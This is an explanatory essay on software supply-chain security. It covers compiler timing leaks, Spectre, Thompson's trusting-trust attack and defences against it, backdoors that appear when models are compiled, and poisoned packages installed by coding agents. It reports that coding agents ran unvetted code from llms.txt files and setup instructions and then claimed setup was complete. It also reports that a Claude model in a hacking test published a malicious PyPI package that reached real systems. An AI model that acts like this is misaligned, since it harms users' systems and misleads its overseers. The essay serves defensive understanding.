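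The branch affects a tiny part of an operation that takes more than 100,000 processor cycles, but a test attack by Purnal still recovered a complete secret key in under ten minutes on a laptop. The attack ran on the same machine as Kyber and measured only the total time of each operation. These timings were enough to check guesses about a message's decrypted contents, and many such checks together revealed the key.

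The leak was visible only to people who examined the machine code or measured its timing. The source was correct by the standards of the field, and the compiled program passed any test of its results. The leak also depended on the compiler's settings. Clang versions 15 to 18 produced the branch when set to produce compact code. With the usual settings for fast code, they produced versions both with and without the branch, and the one without it appeared to be the one that ran.

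Kyber's developers moved the choice into a separate file, so that Clang could no longer infer that the mask had only two possible values. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, replying to Purnal, asked whether this repair would fail once someone turned on optimisation across files. Bernstein prefers to mix in a variable that is always zero but that the compiler must treat as if it could change. That is probably safer, but he admits that it relies on compiler developers not daring to optimise such variables away.

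### How often compilers do this

Kyber was not an isolated case. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six kinds of processor, using many versions of GCC and LLVM at several levels of optimisation. They ran each algorithm eight times in an emulator, a program that imitates a processor. They changed only the secret key between runs and kept even the random numbers the same, so any difference in the branches taken or the memory addresses used depended on the key.

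The researchers tried to remove flaws already in the source code, so that those remaining came from the compilers. Of 5,716 compiled programs, 7.5% had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 6.4% had at least one memory access that did. Some of the flaws were in HACL\*, a library whose developers had formally verified that its source code had no such leaks.

These percentages do not show how much software in use is vulnerable. The study included unusual combinations of compiler and processor, results were better for common processors than for rare ones, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. But some flaws could also have gone undetected in eight runs. Newer compilers tended to introduce more flaws, probably because they optimise more aggressively. Schneider and colleagues found that moving part of one safe calculation into its own function brought a leak back. An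 AI agent could easily make such a change while tidying code, and every test of the program's results would still pass.

### Correct programs on a processor that guesses

In all these incidents, the machine code differed from what the programmer intended. Spectre, which researchers made public in January 2018, can affect a program even when its machine code is exactly right. Njungle and colleagues mention it as an example of how small timing differences can reveal even protected memory.

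Processors often wait for data from main memory. To save time, they guess which way a branch will go, start running the instructions that follow, and throw away the results if the guess was wrong. Consider a program that checks whether a position lies within a list before it reads from that position:

```
if i < length:
    y = table[data[i]]
```

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker runs the program many times with permitted values of i, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
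2. The attacker then chooses an i far beyond the end of the list, at the address of a secret byte. While the processor waits to find out the length, it guesses that i is permitted, reads the secret byte and uses it as a position in the table.
3. The processor discovers the mistake and discards y. But the table entry that it read is still in the cache.
4. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 table entries. If the entries are far enough apart in memory, only one is fast, and its position is the value of the secret byte.

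The source code and the machine code both contained a correct check, but the processor still ran instructions that the check should have blocked. Refinement can hold all the way down to the processor's official description without ruling out this problem, because that description omits the cache and the processor's guesses about which instructions to run next. The processor's designers or researchers measuring real chips could have noticed the problem.

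Writing constant-time code is not a complete defence either, since the processor can guess wrongly and run code that a correct run would skip. Compilers can add instructions that blank out data read after a wrong guess. LLVM offers this protection, but it slows programs down. *VellSSLH* (2026) is designed to add it only where the types in a program show that it is needed. Its tests compare the speed of 24 cryptographic operations, including some from Kyber, with no protection and with two existing forms of it. New attacks keep creating a need for more protections. Clang 24, for instance, is to have an option that makes a related attack called PACMAN harder.

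### Checking the layer where the leak occurs

The best answer to leaks that compilers introduce is a stronger requirement on the compiler. Write Obs_S for what an attacker can observe when the source program runs, and Obs_M for the same when the machine code runs. The compiler should guarantee that

Obs_S(p, s₁) = Obs_S(p, s₂) ⇒ Obs_M(p, s₁) = Obs_M(p, s₂).

The compiler must ensure that if an attacker can't tell two secrets apart by watching the source program run, they can't do so by watching the machine code run either. The compiler may still make both runs faster. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues proved in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (2020) that a modified version of the CompCert compiler meets this requirement, assuming the attacker can see branches and memory addresses.

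However, few people use such compilers. Schneider and colleagues point out that Linux distributions build even their security-critical libraries with GCC and LLVM. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) therefore proposes a smaller change, an instruction that lets programmers mark a particular choice that LLVM must keep constant-time. In early tests, it protected the code at every level of optimisation. But in *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2025), one reviewer, Friedman, was "generally skeptical of this approach", and in May 2026 the change was still failing one of LLVM's automatic tests.

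Cryptographers can also avoid the compiler by writing the most sensitive parts in assembly language. Bernstein considers this the most convincing defence and says such code can be easier to prove correct than C. In *Roughly one in twelve*, bshastry describes an ML-KEM library with proofs that its assembly code is correct and constant-time.

All such proofs depend on a leakage model, which is a list of what the attacker can observe. A longer list reveals more flaws.

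| What the attacker can observe | A flaw that this reveals |
|---|---|
| Which branches the program takes | The branch in Kyber |
| Which memory addresses it uses | Looking up a table entry at a secret position |
| Which numbers it gives to instructions of varying speed | Dividing a secret number |
| What the processor runs after a wrong guess | Spectre |

Division is an easily overlooked source of timing leaks. On many processors, its speed depends on the numbers involved. Trail of Bits' *How we avoided side-channels in our new post-quantum Go cryptography libraries* (2025) notes that the official specification of ML-DSA, a method for digital signatures, calls for several divisions. A programmer or an AI model that follows the specification can therefore create a leak. RustSec, a database of flaws in Rust libraries, records a timing leak in one implementation of ML-DSA. An automatic tool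 found it by searching the compiled code for instructions such as division. Schneider and colleagues' study would have missed such a flaw, because it looked only at branches and memory addresses.

Njungle and colleagues' own tool has the opposite limitation. It runs a compiled program with different secrets and counts how many instructions of each of 13 types the program executes. If the counts differ, the program is not constant-time. The tool detected every flawed program in their tests. But looking up entry 3 of a table takes the same instructions as looking up entry 200, so the counts would match even though the cache might reveal which entry the program used.

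Timing the program on a real processor needs no model. Dudect, a tool that Njungle and colleagues describe, measures a program many times with different inputs and applies a statistical test to the differences. The tester faces the same noise as the attacker. In the login example, detecting a difference of 10 nanoseconds took 180,000 measurements of each guess. Detecting a difference of one nanosecond would take 100 times as many, or 18 million. A test that finds no difference may have taken too few measurements, and the next version of the processor may behave differently.

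An intent-level reviewer can use these tools without reading the code. The specification could include the sentence "The time the check takes must not depend on the stored password", and the reviewer could ask for the report of a tool that examines the compiled program. Bernstein's project runs such a tool automatically on more than 1,300 cryptographic implementations. One of them is a deliberately flawed comparison of 127 characters, much like the login check, and the tool detected the flaw with every compiler tested. The tool can miss leaks in code that its tests do not run. A team also has to repeat the check whenever it changes its compiler or the compiler's settings, even if the source code stays the same.

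## Thompson's compiler attack and the ways to detect it

The compilers behind these leaks had no hidden code, so anyone who studied their source could in principle have worked out what they would do. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a compiler whose behavior cannot be worked out from its source. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, presented the idea in his Turing Award lecture. He had read about the possibility in a US Air Force study of an earlier operating system, Multics.

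### How the attack works

Thompson builds up the attack in three stages, starting with a program that prints its own source code. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, gives a one-line example in Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The text inside the outer quotation marks is a template for the whole program, with a gap at %r. The last instruction fills the gap with the template itself. Thompson points out that such a program can carry any amount of extra material and will reproduce that too.

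The next stage relies on the C compiler being written in C, so that each version compiles the next. C programmers write \v for a character called the vertical tab, which has the number 11. Suppose the compiler doesn't support this yet. Its developers add a line that defines \v as 11, and compile the compiler. They can then change the line to define \v as \v, because the compiler they are now using already contains the 11. The number is no longer in the source, but every later version of the compiler will have it.

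Finally, Thompson adds two pieces of code to the compiler. One checks whether the compiler is working on Unix's login program and, if so, inserts a master password. The other checks whether it is working on the C compiler and, if so, inserts both pieces, using the trick from the first stage. Thompson compiles this altered source once, installs the result, and deletes the two pieces from the source. From then on, anyone who compiles the clean source gets a corrupted compiler.

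In 2023, Cox became the first person to ask Thompson for the original code. It dates from 1975 and consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script. Cox ran it in an emulator of an early version of Unix, where the clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the corrupted one was 12,918. When the corrupted compiler compiled the compiler's clean source, the result was again 12,918 bytes. Cox then rebuilt the login program from its clean source and logged in as the administrator with Thompson's master password.

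Thompson had also tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who copied the corrupted compiler without knowing it was corrupted. A bug in Thompson's code made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself, and the group noticed the growth. They eventually got a clean compiler, but according to Thompson they never worked out what had been wrong.

### What the attack proves

Write C(x) for the program that compiler C makes from source code x, and let x be the compiler's own clean source. A clean compiler H and Thompson's corrupted compiler K satisfy

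H(x) = H and K(x) = K.

No one can therefore tell by reading x which of the two compilers is on their computer. Compiling x again to see whether the same compiler comes out does not help either, since both pass that test. Reading the source code of any other program is also not enough to know what its compiled version does. A programmer could read every line of the login check, correctly conclude that it has no master password, and still run a program that has one.

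Thompson's attack doesn't quite support the broader moral he draws from it: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The master password is still in the machine code, so an expert could find it by reading that code, unless the tool for displaying it was also corrupt. People can also test a compiler without reading it.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, develops a test that Henry Spencer had outlined in a short post in 1998. It needs a second, independent compiler, T. This can be slow and limited, as long as it can compile x. To test a suspect compiler A:

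1. Compile x with T. Call the result B.
2. Compile x again, this time with B.
3. Compare the output, B(x), with A, bit by bit.

A and B will look quite different, because different compilers produced them. But if both are faithful translations of x, they do the same job, so B(x) = A(x) = A. If A is Thompson's compiler K, then B(x) is the clean compiler H, and the comparison fails. (If an older version of the compiler originally produced A, the tester compiles that version's source in step 1.)

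Wheeler gives a formal proof that a match means A corresponds to x, under these assumptions:

- T, the computers and the comparison tool contain nothing that would affect this particular test. They may be malicious in other ways.
- T gives every construct in x the meaning that x relies on.
- The compiler that x describes always produces the same output from the same input.
- The file under test is the one that the computer actually runs.

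A match does not show that x is harmless, so somebody still has to check the source. A mismatch may mean that A is corrupt, that T has a bug, or that the compiler puts the current time into its output.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. It exposed a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had corrupted so that it altered a login program. In a small C compiler, it revealed an ordinary bug in the handling of 8-bit numbers. With GCC, several attempts failed for reasons unrelated to tampering before the two files matched exactly.

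To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt T in the same way as A, usually without knowing which compiler the defender will choose. The defender can repeat the test with several compilers or write one in secret. Cox adds that the defender doesn't need to know in advance which compiler is clean, because a match means either both are clean or both contain the same backdoor.

Wheeler considers the objection that programs written independently can still share faults. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs written separately from the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that the test looks for sabotage, and two teams are very unlikely to write the same self-copying backdoor by accident. His reply is convincing for compilers written by different people, but if one compromised AI model had written both, the same backdoor in each would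 be much less surprising.

AI makes a second compiler cheaper to produce, as Claude's C compiler shows. But GCC has needed a C++ compiler since 2013, so a compiler for C alone can build only older versions. In Carlini's demonstration, Claude's compiler also relied on GCC's assembler and linker. If those were corrupt, they could put the same backdoor in both of the compiler binaries being compared.

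### Rebuilding a program somewhere else

An attacker might use a simpler method and break into the server that builds the login check, leaving the compiler alone. Attackers have done this to real companies. Building the program again on another computer and comparing the two files can reveal the attack, provided that the same source always produces exactly the same file. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that helps developers meet this condition, aims to let several independent parties agree on whether a build was compromised.

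Comparing compiled programs is harder than it sounds because compilers may put the time, the user's name or the current folder into their output. When Cox first compared two copies of Thompson's corrupted compiler, six bytes differed because the source files had different names.

The practice is spreading among open-source projects. According to the May 2026 report from Reproducible Builds, the Linux distribution Debian will ship reproducible packages starting with its next release. Over the previous year, Reproducible Builds introduced a service that monitors Debian's official packages and tries to rebuild them. The developers of the Go programming language have used the same approach to check Ubuntu's copy of their tools without using Ubuntu. Still, Cox wrote in 2023 that almost nobody checks whether the programs they download match the published source.

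Only people with the source code can rebuild a program, so outsiders could not check a company's private login page. But the company could build it on two separately managed servers and compare the resulting files. An intruder would then have to break into both servers to go unnoticed. This check also suits a team that doesn't read code, because the team can compare two files without understanding their contents. It would not catch Thompson's attack if both servers used the same corrupted compiler.

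### The same attack without a compiler

Thompson said he could equally have chosen an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the attack with strip, a much more modest tool that removes information a finished program doesn't need, such as the names programmers gave to its parts. The Linux distribution NixOS runs strip on almost every program it builds, including each new copy of strip.

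NixOS builds its software from a "seed", a small set of prebuilt programs. Malka and colleagues put one altered copy of strip into the seed. This copy altered the next one, which NixOS had built from clean source, and that one altered the copy after it. The researchers then built a complete graphical installer. Of the 3,791 programs in it that people can start from a command line, 3,790 printed a harmless message showing that strip had altered them. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip strip. Every package built successfully, and the installer passed all its functional tests.

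This attack is more robust than Thompson's in one respect. His compiler looked for particular lines of source code, so a programmer who rewrote those lines would have broken the attack, even by accident. Strip works on compiled programs, so its attack is unaffected by changes to the source and reaches programs written in every language.

Malka and colleagues argue that neither double-compiling nor reproducible builds would detect it. They are right about reproducible builds, since two builds from the same seed contain the same alteration. Their argument about double-compiling holds only if the tester changes nothing but the compiler. Wheeler's assumptions cover the compilers' whole environment, and he suggests treating more of that environment as part of the compiler under test. A tester who used an independent copy of strip for the second build should see a mismatch, but few testers would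 have thought of strip.

### Starting from a program small enough to read

Another defence is to make the seed so small that people can check it by hand. Go partly does this. Its compiler never has to compile itself, because each version can be built with an earlier release, back to version 1.4, which is written in C. People still have to trust whichever C compiler builds version 1.4.

Guix, another Linux distribution, went much further in 2023. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* explains that more than 22,000 packages now start from a single 357-byte program. According to the Guix manual, earlier seeds totalled about 250 megabytes, which nobody could realistically inspect.

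The tiny program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes. Its source lists its 357 bytes in hexadecimal, with comments, so someone who knows the processor's instructions can compare the source with the binary by eye. Guix uses hex0 to build a slightly more capable tool, uses that tool to build another, and continues through a series of simple C compilers until it can build GCC.

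The "almost" in the title of LWN's *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023) is accurate, because at the time Guix still needed a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes, over 70,000 times the size of the seed, to run the early steps. It also needed a running Linux kernel, and the method worked only on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. New software can also make bootstrapping harder. The first version of GCC to support RISC-V processors already needed a C++ compiler, so Guix's developers had to add RISC-V support to an older version.

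NixOS has since followed. Malka and colleagues attacked a version with a seed of about twenty ready-made programs. In January 2026, the NixOS developer Atemu reported that the project had merged the last step needed to start from a tiny seed instead. Because that seed has no ready-made strip, the attacker would need another method. In *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), a developers' chat, Atemu lists what the developers still need besides source code: x86-compatible hardware and its firmware, a running kernel, software to carry out the build instructions, and the seed. Helsing's *Trusting trust* describes how the defence company also builds its own tools from a seed, one that people have verified by hand.

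Hardware is the hardest item to remove from that list. Wheeler thinks double-compiling could work for chips in principle, but the tester would have to show that two chips are the same. That is difficult because even working chips have small random defects, and manufacturers often keep the final layout secret from the chip's designers.

Together, these methods can give people good reason to believe that a program matches its source. This makes checking the source much more valuable, whether a person or a tool does it. The methods do not help if an agent wrote the master password into source code that nobody checked.

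### How far a model resembles Thompson's compiler

The security expert Bruce Schneier describes the poisoning of AI training data as Thompson's attack all over again. In an October 2025 article quoted in Sutter's *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and “trusting trust”*, he warns that one poisoned piece of training data can affect millions of applications, and that an attacker may exploit it years later. He writes that "fine-tuning preserves backdoors" and that each phase of training adds to earlier compromises.

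The comparison works better in some respects than in others.

| | Thompson's compiler | A compromised model |
|---|---|---|
| What defines correct behaviour | The compiler's source code | Nothing equally exact |
| How the compromise survives | The compiler copies it into the next version | Later training starts from the same weights |
| What comes out | Machine code, which hardly anyone reads | Source code, which people and tools can check |
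| How to test for it | Double-compiling | No equivalent test |

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, adjusts the existing weights rather than replacing them, so it is more like patching an old program than rebuilding it from source. Schneier's rule is probably too strong, since further training might weaken or erase a backdoor. But developers who don't know what the backdoor is can't reliably tell whether it is gone.

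Training a new model from scratch discards the old weights, but not any poisoned data that the developers reuse. The process would most resemble Thompson's compiler if the old model also wrote training data or code for the new one. This is plausible, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Unlike Thompson's compiler, which left no trace in the source, a compromised model would still have to act through text and code that others can inspect.

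A model is harder to check than a compiler because it has no source code. Thompson's victims had clean source code, which a second compiler could have turned into a clean compiler. Training data does not determine a model's behaviour the way source code determines a compiler's. A second training run would normally produce different weights even if nobody had interfered, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* describes the weights as code that nobody wrote and that people have little control over. It concludes that security depends on interpretability, the study of what a network's weights compute.

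On the other hand, a model's output is much easier to check. If a compromised model writes the login check, it has to put the master password somewhere in the source code. It might disguise the password as an innocent mistake, such as a rule that accepts empty passwords, but a careful reader or a second tool might still find it. People who review only the intent lose that chance unless something else checks the code.

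### When compiling changes a model

Companies often compile neural networks too, to make them run faster on particular hardware. The compiler may change the order of a network's calculations, which can affect the result because computers round numbers as they go. With rounding to three significant digits, for example, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

These differences are normally tiny. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared three image classifiers before and after compilation, on 100 images each. The outputs differed by less than one part in a million, and no classification changed.

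They then designed classifiers in which the tiny differences mattered. Before compilation, adding a small pattern to an image had no effect, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, the same pattern made the classifiers give the attacker's chosen answer at least 96% of the time in every test, while the classifications of ordinary images barely changed. The compilers were unmodified official versions. Thompson hid the sabotage in the compiler, whereas these researchers hid it in the model, where it had no effect until someone compiled the model.

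Chen and colleagues also looked for the effect in 100 of the most popular models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In 31 of them, they found inputs for which compilation unintentionally changed the model's answer. This is less alarming than a deliberate backdoor, because they searched for inputs on which the model was almost undecided between two answers. The deliberate attacks were on fairly small image and text classifiers, so it is unclear how well they would work on the much larger models that write code.

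The results show that a company should test the compiled model it will use, on the hardware where it will run. In one experiment, the backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with one combination of compiler and hardware, and no better than chance with the other five.

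## Attacks through build systems and the packages that agents install

The attackers who broke into the software company SolarWinds inserted a backdoor into its product Orion during the build, without a corrupted compiler or a lasting change to the source code. Many organisations, including US federal agencies, used Orion to manage their computer networks. *SUNSPOT*, a report by CrowdStrike, one of the firms that investigated, describes a hidden program on the server where SolarWinds built Orion. Every second, the program checked whether a build had started. If so, it replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, waited for the build to finish, and put the original back.

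The attackers took care to keep the developers from noticing. Their program first checked that the file was the expected version, because a mismatch could have broken the build and prompted someone to investigate. The added code also turned off compiler warnings about itself.

According to Krebs on Security (2021), the attackers rehearsed by adding test code to an update in October 2019 and were inserting the real backdoor by February 2020. SolarWinds signed the backdoored software and sent it to customers as an ordinary update. The signature was genuine, but it showed only that the file came from SolarWinds. The attack became public in December 2020. SecurityWeek reports that only a few hundred customers seem to have received further malware, so the attackers were apparently selective.

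Someone could have read every line in Orion's repository without finding the backdoor, because the compiler was reading a different file from the one stored there. A reproducible build on a separate server could have revealed the swap.

### The release archive that differed from the repository

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools for Linux and similar systems. Its source code was available in a public repository and in release archives, which are packaged copies that Linux distributions can build from. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that the repository held most of the malicious code, disguised as compressed test files, but that the line that activated it during a build was only in the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that looking at the repository revealed nothing wrong.

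The target was OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. OpenSSH does not use XZ directly, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to work with another system library, which uses XZ. The backdoor therefore reached OpenSSH through a dependency that OpenSSH's own developers had not chosen.

Rebuilding the program would have exposed the SolarWinds attack but not this one. Two servers building from the same archive would both have produced the backdoor, and their files could have matched exactly. To find it, someone had to compare the archive with the repository.

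### Half a second

Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor because logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time. A tool for finding memory errors had also reported problems. When Freund timed a login under a nonexistent username, OpenSSH refused it in 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. Freund first suspected Debian's package, then traced the problem to XZ itself.

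Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* describes Freund as a developer of the database PostgreSQL, and he wrote in his report, "I am *not* a security researcher". OpenSSH had responded correctly both times, but Freund wanted to know why it took half a second longer, and he had the skill to trace the delay through several layers of other people's code. Someone who checked only that OpenSSH let the right people in would have had no reason to investigate.

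It would be a mistake to rely on another discovery like Freund's. The attackers had already released version 5.6.1 to try to fix the memory errors, and a faster backdoor might have given him nothing to investigate. Luckily, few distributions had adopted the compromised releases, and most of those had included them only in pre-release versions.

A team that doesn't read code can copy part of Freund's method by recording how long each operation takes and having an agent find the cause of any unexplained increase. But an agent asked only to speed up a slow login might do so without finding out why it had become slow.

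### When an agent chooses the package

Most programs rely on packages, which are other people's code that developers download from a public registry. The largest registries include npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone with an email address can publish on either, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. Installing a package can also run its code before the program that needs it starts.

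A developer who adds a package by hand has to type its name and may look at its page first. A coding agent can choose and install several packages during a task, often with the same access as its user. Someone who asked for a login page and checks only that it works may not know which packages the agent installed.

Agents often get package names from documentation. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises the site for AI models. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files. On a software company's site, the file often includes installation commands.

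Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes a test of these files by researchers at an Israeli startup. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies the startup as Pandex. The researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. On 120 sites, the files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that did nothing except contact their server when run.

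The first response from a Fortune 500 company arrived within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also reported the chain of programs that had led to each installation. Coding agents appeared in these chains, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

A few dozen installations don't show how often agents comply, because nobody knows how many read the files and ignored the commands. Pandex may also benefit from the alarm its findings cause. But the experiment showed that agents inside real companies would run a stranger's code on instructions from a vendor's website. Tom's Hardware adds that somebody had already used one of the abandoned names to spread real malware.

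This attack can work without anyone tampering with the documentation. In a passage that a reader quotes under Schneier's post, Alon Hertz of the research team explains that the instruction can be harmless when a company writes it. It becomes dangerous later, when someone else claims the name.

Refusing obviously bad requests is not enough protection. guillermopower's *AI CODING AGENTS CANNOT TELL GOOD SETUP INSTRUCTIONS FROM MALICIOUS ONES* summarises tests by Aadesh Bagmar and Pushkar Saraf in which agents refused to install malware when asked directly, but installed it when a project's setup instructions led them to it. The agents then reported that setup was complete.

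An AI model has also exploited this gap as the attacker. In a test of hacking ability, Claude found a document with instructions for developers to install a package missing from PyPI, and it published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the model, Mythos 5, believed this was part of a simulation. According to Sophos, the package was available for about an hour and reached 15 real systems.

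One of those systems was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to analyse them. Such scanners may have contacted Pandex's server too, so counting responses alone could have been misleading. Tracing the programs behind each installation was a good way to tell agents from scanners.

### Packages that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers one of these names and waits for someone to install the package.

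The newest measurements come from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), which tested five models on almost 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. In a 2024 study that used the same questions, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The open model in the new study did about as well as the others, but the best commercial models have hardly improved.

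Claude Sonnet 4.6 included at least one invented package in 2.75% of its answers. If answers were independent, a developer who asked 100 similar questions would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one answer with an invented package (1 − 0.9725¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94). Most invented packages would do no harm, because trying to install a package that doesn't exist produces an error.

Attackers have registered few of the names so far. Of 2,282 invented names, someone had registered 25 about six months later. At least one of those carried malware, while others were empty or may have belonged to researchers. Churilov had accidentally left a list of the most widely shared invented names online during that time. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the comparison was small and could have detected only a large increase. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages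 that the registries had since removed.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could target users of several companies' models. More than half of the 104 differed from a real package's name by one character, which a reviewer skimming a list of new packages could easily miss.

The study's rates are probably too high for today's agents, because its models came out between October 2025 and March 2026 and answered without looking anything up. An agent that searches the registry first should invent fewer names. But rates also depend heavily on the question. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that people can run on their own computers and found invented names in 0 to 10% of routine tasks but 40 to 73% of tasks designed to provoke them.

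Agents can also pass invented package names to one another. Vaughan (2026) recounts how the made-up name react-codeshift spread to 237 repositories through AI-written instruction files for agents, although nobody had planted it deliberately. Vaughan also describes researchers deliberately writing an instruction file that steered agents towards an attacker's package during ordinary work.

### Real packages that attackers take over

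An agent can install malware even when it picks a well-known package. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that this took six minutes. The malware was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and it reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

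CoderLegion reports that the worm wrote itself into the settings of Claude Code, a coding agent, and of a popular code editor, so that it would start again when the developer used them. Removing the bad package would not have been enough to get rid of the worm. Grafana Labs, one of the companies the attack hit, says outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

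Installing the agent itself can also bring in malware. ppb1701 warns in *Do Not Blow Your Cover* that people who installed or updated Claude Code through npm during about three hours on 31 March 2026 may have received a malicious version of axios, a package for making web requests. Anthropic now recommends a different installer.

### Writing the function instead of importing it

Agents could also reduce this risk by using fewer packages. gvrooyen points out in *Trusting Trust in 2026* that, with an agent, writing a check for whether a number is even is easier than importing one. An attacker who takes over a package can't use it to reach programs that don't depend on it. The new code also goes into the project's own repository, where people and tools can inspect it.

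The benefit depends on how many packages a team can remove. Suppose a program uses 400 packages and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of delivering malware. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 3.9%. Replacing 100 trivial packages with the agent's own code reduces this to about 3.0%. The remaining packages tend to be large ones, such as TanStack's, which would be much harder to replace.

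Replacing a package with home-made code is reasonable for a task like checking whether a number is even, but for security code, such as password checks, it could easily make things worse. Codex's home-made token signing, described earlier, did not guard against timing attacks, and a well-maintained library probably would have. Home-made code also misses the fixes prompted by a library's other users. gvrooyen warns that the model, the software around it and everything it reads become new routes for attack.

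### What each defence closes

The usual defences work at different points between the source code and the finished installation.

| Defence | Gap it closes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions: install only an exact version with a known fingerprint | A new release replaces the one that the team tested | A version that was already malicious when the team chose it |
| Provenance: a signed record of where and how a build took place | An impostor publishes a package without controlling the real source | Malicious source code, or malicious code inside the real build |
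| Component lists | A team doesn't know which of its products contain a bad package | Any package that nobody yet knows is bad |
| Install allowlists: the agent may install only approved packages | The agent installs an invented or abandoned name | A malicious new version of an approved package |
| Install delays: wait some days before using a new release | Attackers publish malware that someone soon discovers | Malware that stays hidden for longer than the delay |

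Allowlists are particularly useful for people who review only the intent, because someone who cannot judge a package's code can still ask who publishes it, how old it is and who else uses it. Checking only that a package exists is much weaker, because the package passes as soon as an attacker registers its name. Raj and Sahu therefore follow this check with a second one that looks for suspicious features of the package's name and registry entry.

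### Genuine provenance on malicious packages

A provenance record is easy to mistake for a safety certificate. SLSA is a standard for protecting builds, and Sigstore is a service that signs the resulting records. A typical record identifies the build service that made a file, the file's fingerprint, and the source code it was built from. It doesn't describe what the program does, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether the program meets its specification.

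TanStack's malicious packages had valid provenance. According to *TanStack and the provenance gap*, TanStack followed the recommended practice, in which people cannot publish packages directly and an automatic process builds and signs every release. SLSA (2026) explains how the attackers got in:

1. They proposed a change to the project, and a badly configured automatic check ran their code with the project's own privileges.
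2. Their code planted malicious files in a store that later builds reused.
3. The official release process picked up those files, which took its temporary publishing credential and used it to publish the packages.

The signed records correctly listed TanStack's repository, release process and build service, so a customer who checked all three would have found nothing wrong.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes the security company StepSecurity as saying that the packages had provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA disputes this and says the build service met only Level 2, which requires an authentic record from a hosted service. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from affecting one another or reaching the signing key. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but Level 3's added requirements do rule out the second step and the theft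 of the credential. Even at Level 3, provenance can show only that the service faithfully turned the source into a package. If an agent had written a master password into the source, the package would include it and still have valid provenance.

A provenance record would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds attack either, since the real build server was compiling what appeared to be the official source. It could have helped with XZ. If distributions had accepted only archives built automatically from the repository, the attackers would have had to put the missing line in the repository, where anyone who looked could have seen it.

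Both TanStack runs that published malicious packages ended in test failures, but by then the packages were already public. SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes something. A team could set up and understand this alert without reading the code.

### How long to wait

Several recent attacks were so short that a delay of a few days would have avoided them.

| Attack | Time before someone caught or removed it | Would a seven-day delay have avoided it? |
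|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May 2026 | 20 minutes | Yes |
| Bitwarden's command-line tool, April 2026 | 93 minutes | Yes |
| axios, March 2026 | About three hours | Yes |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About five weeks | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About ten months | No |

The TanStack time comes from *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem*, where Reinhardt says an outside researcher caught the attack. This is encouraging because it means a delay can work even if most users wait, since researchers and automatic scanners can examine a new release in the meantime.

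Waiting also delays security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions for urgent ones, and an attacker may try to make a malicious release look urgent. A delay is also little help against a package under an invented name, which can sit in the registry for months until a model suggests it. By then the package would be old enough to pass, and perhaps no researcher would have had a reason to examine it.

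## When AI writes the code, the tests and the review

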